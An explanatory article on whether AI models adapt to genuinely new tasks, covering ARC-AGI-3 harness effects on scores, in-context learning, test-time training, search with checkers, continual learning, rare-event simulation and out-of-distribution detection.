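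Generating Brainfuck from Python turns an unfamiliar task into a mostly familiar one. People have long published programs that translate other languages into Brainfuck, so the approach may not have been new to the models, but they still had to build and debug a version that followed Brainfuck's rules. The six agents scored within 7 percentage points of one another on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing ordinary Python projects, but their scores here spanned 88 points, so high scores on familiar work did little to predict which agents could adapt.

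### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

The researcher François Chollet designed the first ARC test in 2019 to measure how well a system handles puzzles it has not practised. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o about 5% four years later. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 75.7%. A harder version followed, on which the best entry in a 2025 contest with limited computing power scored 24%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests. (Some contest entries also used test-time training, which updates the weights on each puzzle.)

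ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small video games that come without instructions. The player must work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the player takes relative to a human baseline, so a model that finishes every game but takes many unnecessary actions does not get full marks. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, from a group of about 500 members of the public.

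When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes each game screen to the model and the model's chosen action back to the game.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI uses these settings in its own products.

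Astra's scores with the two harnesses, at different settings for how much it reasons, were:

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Keeping its earlier work helped Astra more than reasoning longer about each move. The puzzles are just as new to the model with the Provider Adapter, which gives it no information about the games and no way to run code. But only the Standard score is comparable with earlier ones. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW points this out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admits that its own coverage did the same. The fair comparison is between Astra's Standard score of 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. On the public games, OpenAI's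 two settings raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Other developers report similar effects. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports its own result of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The phrase "humans can solve 100%" means that people could solve every game, not that each person solved them all. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

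The games used for the official score are not public, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised their solutions. But the type of game was no longer new, because twenty-five examples had been available for months, and a developer could have used them to make thousands of similar games for training. OpenAI has not published what Astra was trained on, so the result shows that the model can quickly learn new games of this type, but not how well it would have played its first game of this type.

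### Open problems and untrained tasks

Even research problems listed as unsolved need to be checked for contamination, because the list's editors may not know of a published solution. Feng, Trinh and colleagues applied Google's Gemini to 700 conjectures listed as open in a public database of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. According to Sharma and Chopra's summary, the project dealt with 13 of them. Gemini's solutions to five appeared to be new, and it found existing solutions to the other eight.

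Companies have since announced larger successes. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that closed loops can cover every line exactly twice in any network of points and lines that stays connected when any one line is removed. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi relays Anthropic's claim that its model Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. If these solutions are correct, the models did not copy them from a published answer, though they may have combined published methods, as human mathematicians usually do. The announcements also leave out the problems that the same models failed to solve, so they are weak evidence of the success rate.

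Claims about skills outside the training data are harder to assess. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can control robots even for tasks on which it was never explicitly trained, but it may still have trained on a great deal of related text, images and code. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

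In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes asking the same model to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console, a task for which he knew of no public instructions. The model read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six playable games on its first attempt. This was a single informal trial, but as in the Brainfuck sessions, the model could get the missing information from its surroundings.

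### An interpolative database or reusable procedures?

Chollet has described a language model as an interpolative database of programs. In his account, training stores a vast number of small procedures, and a prompt retrieves one or a blend of several. The model can handle anything close to what it has stored, but it cannot assemble a new program for a truly new problem. If he is right, enlarging the database should not help much with puzzles that are designed to be new.

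The slow progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4o on the first ARC test supported this. When o3 did much better, Chollet accepted that it could adapt to new tasks, and suggested that it did so by searching through possible chains of thought. His account can still be right about older models, but it no longer implies that systems built from them can't adapt. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize also expected that even an AI able to solve the games would need more exploration than a person. This was wrong, as Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the human baseline.

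Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do badly on outliers, meaning cases outside the space of their training examples. His *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) describes a network trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1111, it outputs 1110. Backpropagation updates the weight on an input in proportion to that input. Since the last digit is 0 in every training example, the weights on it never change, and the network never learns to copy a 1 there.

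Marcus's argument is correct for that network, and networks failed on the "jump" commands in SCAN in much the same way. But current language models can copy odd numbers after seeing only even ones in the prompt, because they learned how to copy by training on other text. His argument therefore applies only to what lies outside all of that text, and nobody can say exactly what that includes. The strong form of the argument implied that models would fail at games and programming languages they had hardly seen, but the best agents now succeed at both.

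In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus argued that models which succeed by writing and running code are hybrids of a neural network and a symbolic program, as he had long recommended. The Brainfuck results fit that description, since GPT-5.4 solved 79 problems with its generators but only 29 without them. The official ARC-AGI-3 results do not fit it, because neither harness could run code. Astra tracked the games in a compact algebraic notation, but the network invented and applied that notation itself.

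The opposing view is that broad training teaches a model general procedures it can reuse elsewhere. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* by fine-tuning two models with 8 billion weights on abstract logic and number puzzles that contained no facts about the world. Performance on realistic tasks in ordinary language, such as detective stories and checking claims from Twitter, rose by up to 14.6 points, compared with up to 56 points on the puzzles themselves. The puzzles covered three kinds of reasoning, and practice in deduction carried over best. Training on a mixture of all three helped less with the realistic tasks than training on any one of them. The models had also read a lot of ordinary reasoning in pretraining, so the puzzles may have strengthened procedures they already had.

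Several results contradict what this view predicts. If general programming skill were enough, the best models should have been able to write simple Brainfuck programs with a manual and three examples, but they solved almost none of the problems. Weaker agents did not benefit from a clear description of a winning strategy. In Pang and Wang's study, a strategy that worked on 90% of problems gave way to guessing when the problems got harder. And if more pretraining kept producing more general procedures, models should have done well on the first ARC test long before o3.

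Both sides can explain almost any single result after the fact, by attributing a success to something similar in the training data or a failure to a poor harness or too small a model. The weather researchers settled a question of this kind by deleting the strong cyclones from the training data and training again. Researchers could do the same for language models by training two large models that differ only in whether their data include, say, puzzle games or any mention of Brainfuck, and testing both with the same tools. Zeng and colleagues did this for the number zero, but only with small models. Doing it for a leading model would mean paying for a second full training run, and no company has published such a comparison.

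## Can a trained model adapt when it meets something new?

Developers usually finish training a model before anyone uses it, and its weights then stay fixed, which is why Chollet, in the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, describes such a model as a static interpolative database. A fixed network can still adapt to a new case, as in the long Brainfuck sessions, but only if it receives information about that case. The remedies differ mainly in where that information comes from.

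| Remedy | Information about the new case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Text or examples in the prompt | Long prompts, and nothing lasts beyond them |
| Test-time training | A few examples with right answers | A separate training run for each task |
| Search with a checker | Scores for the model's own attempts | Thousands of attempts and a reliable checker |
| Continual learning | New examples as they arrive | Damage to old skills and to later learning |
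| Simulated rare events | A simulator and a chosen target | Computation, and errors in the simulator |
| Detecting novelty | The input alone | False alarms, and a fallback for flagged cases |

### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning means picking up a task from the prompt, with no change to the weights. Given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a language model continues with "dog". It may have learned nothing from the prompt, though, since its pretraining data included plenty of French. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues avoided this problem in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) by training small transformers from scratch only on numbers.

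Each training prompt used a new random function of 20 numbers, y = w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀. The prompt listed example inputs with their outputs, and the transformer had to predict the output for the next input. If the function took two numbers instead, the examples (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → −1 would give the weights 2 and −1, so the answer for (3, 2) would be 4. Determining a function of 20 numbers takes 20 examples.

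The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1. Its training included 32 million functions, but using the closest of those would have given an error of about 0.2. The transformer had therefore learned a procedure for working out new functions, nearly as accurate as least squares, the standard statistical method.

The procedure did not extend to other families of functions. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a transformer of the same size on straight lines and sine waves. It predicted well when the examples came from a line or a wave, but erratically when they came from a weighted sum of the two, unless one part dominated. A transformer trained on linear functions with only 2 non-zero weights out of 20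 also did badly when tested on functions with all 20 non-zero.

A model can adapt to new tasks even when its training covered only part of the range. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) treated each linear function as a direction in ten-dimensional space and trained transformers only on directions within some angle of a fixed one. When that angle was above about 120°, the transformers did about equally well on every direction, including the one opposite the fixed direction, while at smaller angles they did well only inside the training range. On directions outside the training range, a statistician who knew the range and reasoned perfectly from it would have done worse than the transformers trained above 120°, because they would have ruled those directions out.

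In ten dimensions, a 120° range already contains about 94% of all directions, so the gap in the training data is smaller than it sounds. The test functions were also all still linear, so the result does not contradict the failure on sums of lines and waves.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether large language models can learn from new material in the prompt. Experts invented the material, such as the laws of a fictional country, altered existing content or drew on obscure sources. The prompt contains everything the task requires. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the 1,899 tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the material, the solving rate was below 1%. The ten models averaged only 11.8% on tasks that involve finding a pattern in data or reasoning within a simulated environment.

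The scoring is strict, because an answer has to meet all of about 17 criteria. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. The criteria are mostly fair, though, since *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of them to the task or its material. It also found that twelve methods for helping models use the material gave limited gains over putting all of it in the prompt.

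Scores have risen slowly since. *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) gives 28.1% as the best reported result, which GPT-5.1 achieved with an added method that writes a specification and checks the answer against it. The published scores cited here don't include any from GPT-6 Astra, so they may understate what the strongest models can do.

Training can improve a model's ability to learn from context. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, the AllSpark Team (2026) took 3,515 public documents, changed the names and numbers in them, and had a stronger model answer questions about them. The team kept only the questions it answered much better with the document than without it. Fine-tuning on the answers raised a 35-billion-weight model's score on CL-bench from 13.7% to 22.8%, and subsequent reinforcement learning raised it to 24.6%. Reinforcement learning alone reached only 16.9%, probably because, without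 fine-tuning, the model rarely met enough criteria to get a useful reward.

### Training on the test case itself

Test-time training updates the weights on the new case before answering. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, applied it to the first ARC test, in which each puzzle comes with two to seven example pairs. They started with a language model fine-tuned on artificial puzzles, then did the following for every test puzzle:

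1. Hide the output of one example pair and treat it as the question, with the other pairs as examples. Repeating this for each pair turns four examples into four practice puzzles with known answers.
2. Make more practice puzzles by flipping and rotating the grids, swapping colours and reordering the examples, up to a limit of 250.
3. Train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, on these puzzles for a few gradient steps.
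4. Have the adapted model solve several flipped and rotated versions of the real puzzle, undo the changes, and submit the two most common answers.

On 80 puzzles, this raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-weight model from 5% to 29%. The method solved 55% fewer puzzles without the flips and other transformations, and 24% fewer when all puzzles shared one adapter. An 8-billion-weight model reached 53.0% on the full public validation set of 400 puzzles, and 61.9% when combined with a method that searches for programs.

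Much of the gain came from the designers' knowledge that flipping every grid in an ARC puzzle leaves its rule intact in mirrored form. But the method also helped without such knowledge, raising accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult language tasks.

The practice puzzles need correct answers, which an ARC puzzle provides in its examples. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal comes without a label, so earlier methods for images trained the network on tasks that don't need one, such as filling in hidden parts of the photograph. This adapts the network to the look of the image but cannot teach it the animal's name.

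### Search with a checker

If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, 500 independent attempts will include at least one success 99.3% of the time. But if no one can tell which attempts are correct, picking one at random still gives the right answer only 1% of the time. Taking the most common answer helps only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong answer, which is unlikely for a problem the model usually fails.

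The harder a problem is for the model, the more accurate the checker has to be. If the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, those 500 attempts yield about five right answers and five wrong ones that pass. If the model succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, about 100 wrong answers pass for every right one.

Some problems have solutions that can be checked almost perfectly. For example, a program can be tested for correctness and timed. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) combines search with test-time training on problems like this. Its method, TTT-Discover, runs reinforcement learning on a single problem and costs about $500 per run. Each run has 50 rounds of 512 attempts, and new attempts often start from good earlier ones.

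The aim is one excellent solution, so the method does not maximise the average reward R. It maximises

log (average of e^(βR))

where a larger β gives more weight to the best attempts. Suppose that one approach always scores 5, and another scores 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average, 5 against 1, but with β = 1 the formula gives 5 for the first and about 7.7 for the second. If the existing record is 8, only the second can beat it.

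With an openly available model, TTT-Discover beat the best known results on most of the problems the researchers tried:

| Problem | Best human result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| Program for one graphics chip (A100), running time | 4,531 µs | 2,198 µs |
| The same on a newer chip (H100) | 1,371 µs | 1,161 µs |
| Removing noise from single-cell data, score | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Programming contest, score | 566,997 | 567,062 |
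| Erdős's minimum overlap problem, upper bound | 0.380927 | 0.380876 |

The last two improvements are about 0.01%. Even an improvement this small is a new result in mathematics, but it does not show that the model had a fundamentally new idea. The method also needs a continuous reward, so that some failed attempts score better than others.

Changing the weights may not be necessary either. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the weight updates in TTT-Discover with a written memory of lessons from earlier attempts and kept the rest of the method. They report better results on all five mathematical tasks tested, with 83% to 85% less computation.

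### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

A test-time adapter serves one task. Continual learning aims for lasting improvement, as new examples keep changing the weights over a model's whole life.

One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during training on new ones. In the one-weight model from earlier, suppose the old task has its lowest loss at w = 0 and the new one at w = 1. Training on the new task alone moves w to 1 and ruins performance on the old task, because examples that are no longer in the training data don't contribute to the gradient. McCloskey and Cohen described this in 1989, after a network that had learned to add one to a number lost that skill while learning to add two.

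Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data, restores the missing terms but requires storing and reusing the old data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, instead added a penalty for changing weights that matter to old tasks:

loss on the new task + (c/2) × sum of Fᵢ × (wᵢ − old wᵢ)²

Here Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old skills depend on weight i. In the one-weight model, with c and F both equal to 1, training ends at w = 0.5. The penalty protects old skills well when the new task can use other weights, but when both tasks need the same weight, it can only produce a compromise between them.

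A network can also lose the ability to learn new tasks, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Nature, 2024), Dohare and colleagues trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of ImageNet photograph. They tested the network only on the current task, so forgetting earlier tasks could not lower its score. Its accuracy fell from about 89% on an early task to about 77% on the 2,000th, roughly what a network without hidden layers achieves.

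This happens partly because some ReLU units come to output zero for every input. Their slope is then zero, so no gradient reaches their weights and they stop learning. The remaining weights also tend to grow large, and the features become less varied. In another experiment, a simulated walking robot got worse at adapting as the researchers repeatedly changed the friction of the ground.

Ordinary training starts from varied, small random weights, but this variety disappears as training continues. To keep restoring it, Dohare and colleagues used a method called continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a very small share of the least useful units to new random weights. The method maintained accuracy over 5,000 tasks. The networks were far smaller than current language models, so the experiments don't show how quickly a large model would lose plasticity.

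Companies mostly avoid these problems by keeping a released model's weights fixed and training a new version later. Between versions, adaptation depends on what the system can store as text. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* measures whether systems improve over sequences of related tasks, 301 in all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with in-context learning scored highest of 12 systems, with an average reward of 0.196. The same model in Claude Code, a tool for programming agents, scored 0.185 and cost more to run. Snorkel AI reported these figures itself, and the newest models are not among the top-ranked systems.

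### Can models learn from failure?

Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, left the company in 2026 to work on this problem. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he says "there isn't a very good mechanism" for a model to update its knowledge after it fails. He would not call a system AGI unless it could get itself unstuck on a hard problem, and he describes AI training as fragile compared with human learning.

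Several results from the same year partly answer this. TTT-Discover updates a model's weights in response to weak attempts as well as good ones, and Chen and colleagues' negative rewards, described earlier, let training use problems on which every attempt had failed. Failures can also help without any change to the weights. In *Context Language Models* (2026), agents spent twelve hours improving software. Those that managed what stayed in their context kept improving the whole time, while those with the basic harness stopped improving within the first two hours.

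In the discovery experiments, however, the system received a score for each attempt, and the improvement applied only to the problem it was working on. Tworek's criticism is wrong if it means that a model cannot recover from mistakes within a long task. It is still largely right about lasting knowledge, because a model's weights don't change when it fails in ordinary use.

### Manufacturing rare events

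Developers can also try to give a model the missing experience in advance by simulating events that are absent from the historical record. But running a simulator until a rare event happens by chance is inefficient. If an event requires three independent developments that each have a 10% chance, it occurs on average once in 1,000 simulations, so 400 simulations will probably contain none.

Rare-event sampling concentrates effort on promising simulations. In this example, about 40 of the 400 get through the first stage. The program stops the others and copies the survivors until there are 400 again, then does the same at the second stage. After the third stage, about 40 simulations contain the event. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions that passed each stage, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, so the copying doesn't inflate it.

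For weather, it is hard to tell which simulations are promising. *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) used a physics-based climate model to produce the simulations and a fast AI model to forecast where each was heading, then selected the promising ones. With 400 simulations, this method accurately estimated the temperature of a week-long heatwave that occurs once in 50,000 years in that climate model. Without the selection, 400 simulated summers gave accurate estimates only for heatwaves that occur at least once every 50 years or so.

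When the AI model generated the weather itself, its estimates were biased even for heatwaves that occur once every few decades. But the method only used it to rank the simulations, and a bad ranking wastes computation without biasing the probabilities. For events that occur once in 10,000 years, the method was typically about 100 times as efficient as direct simulation, although the gain in precision over France was smaller. The climate model is simplified, and the study does not test how well the model's extremes match real ones.

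Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used gradients to find extreme storms directly. Training keeps the inputs fixed and changes the weights, but they kept the weights of a weather model fixed and changed the input, the state of the atmosphere two to four days before the storm. Their loss had three parts:

(distance from the target pressure at a chosen place and time)² + c₁ × (size of the change to the starting state)² + c₂ × (size of the jump in the first hour)²

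The second part keeps the start close to real weather, and the third suppresses artificial noise. The model, NeuralGCM, combines equations of atmospheric motion with a neural network, and backpropagation runs through both.

They started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in 2022, and tried to produce a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012. In the unaltered forecast, Fiona reached Nova Scotia with a central pressure of 976 hPa. After 1,000 gradient steps, the altered storm turned towards the East Coast and deepened to 919 hPa, well below Sandy's 940. None of 1,000 random changes of similar size produced anything close to it. Four other hurricanes gave similar results, with pressures between 922 and 936 hPa.

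Most of the effect came from changes to the surrounding atmosphere, especially a trough of low pressure that merged with the hurricane. Observations suggest that this trough was near the limit of what has occurred at that time of year. The method does not estimate how likely the storm is, and the model's grid is too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. A gradient search may also exploit errors in a model, as with the learned penalty that was wrong outside its data. Two finer versions of NeuralGCM gave 927 and 929 hPa from the altered starting conditions, which makes a simple grid error less likely, but the researchers have not yet tested those conditions in a traditional high-resolution model.

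In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained simulated road users to create dangerous situations, then adjusted the crash rate to account for how much more often those situations occurred than in normal traffic. This made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than simulating ordinary traffic.

All these methods require someone to know what to simulate. Hakim and Agrawal chose the place, the time and the pressure, and Lancelin and colleagues chose a week of heat in a particular region. Neither search could find a kind of disaster its designers had not specified. Simulating a school bus would have revealed Waymo's fault only if the simulation had continued after the car first stopped. Hakim and Agrawal suggest training weather models on manufactured storms, but have not yet tested whether this improves forecasts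 of real ones.

### Recognising an unfamiliar case

A system with no information about a new case could still recognise that the case is unfamiliar, then decline to answer or call for help. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to make this possible. The simplest detector flags an input when the network's highest class probability is low. But a ReLU network's scores continue in straight lines beyond its training data, so the scores for two classes usually drift further apart with distance, making the network more confident where it has no data. If two classes' scores differ by 1 at the edge of the data, the network gives one class a probability of 73%. If the difference then grows by 1.5 per unit of distance, that probability exceeds 99.9999% ten units further out.

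Other detectors use the network's features to measure how far an input is from the nearest training examples. They avoid that error, but they miss differences that the features do not represent. False alarms are also a problem when new cases are rare. If one case in 1,000 is new, and a detector flags 95% of new cases and 5% of familiar ones, fewer than 2% of the cases it flags are new.

Fang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no method can learn to detect new kinds of input well in general. A detector learns only from familiar cases, but the best cut-off also depends on the new ones. For example, suppose familiar cases are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and half of all future cases are new. If the new cases are spread evenly between 8 and 12, flagging everything above 8 gives 10% errors, and flagging everything above 10 gives 25%. If they lie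 between 10 and 12 instead, flagging above 8 still gives 10% errors, but flagging above 10 gives none. The training data are the same in both situations, so they cannot determine which cut-off to use.

In this example, some new cases look exactly like familiar ones. Fang and colleagues showed that learning can fail even without such overlap, if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the learner can choose only from a limited set of detectors. Detection becomes learnable under certain restrictions on the possible distributions, so a detector can work well for a known kind of novelty, such as a new camera.

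Conformal prediction gives a firm guarantee, but under an assumption that new situations violate. It turns a single prediction into a range. For a temperature forecast, the procedure could be:

1. Set aside 99 past cases that the model did not train on, and measure its error on each.
2. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, say 3 °C.
3. For every new forecast, report the predicted temperature plus or minus 3 °C.

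The range contains the true temperature at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is. This is because the new error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 errors, and in 90 of those ranks it is no larger than the 90th smallest old error. The argument assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. If the weather changes so that typical errors double, the new error is more likely to be among the largest. For normally distributed errors, the same range would contain the true temperature only about 59% of the time.

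The 90% is also an average over all cases, so a method that covers 90.9% of common cases and none of the rarest 1% meets the guarantee. In 2019, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues extended the guarantee to covariate shift by reweighting the old cases to match how often each kind appears in use. As in training, reweighting fails for kinds of cases that are missing from the old data.

Declining to answer is useful only if a person or another system can take over. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's remote assistants could not take over fast enough.
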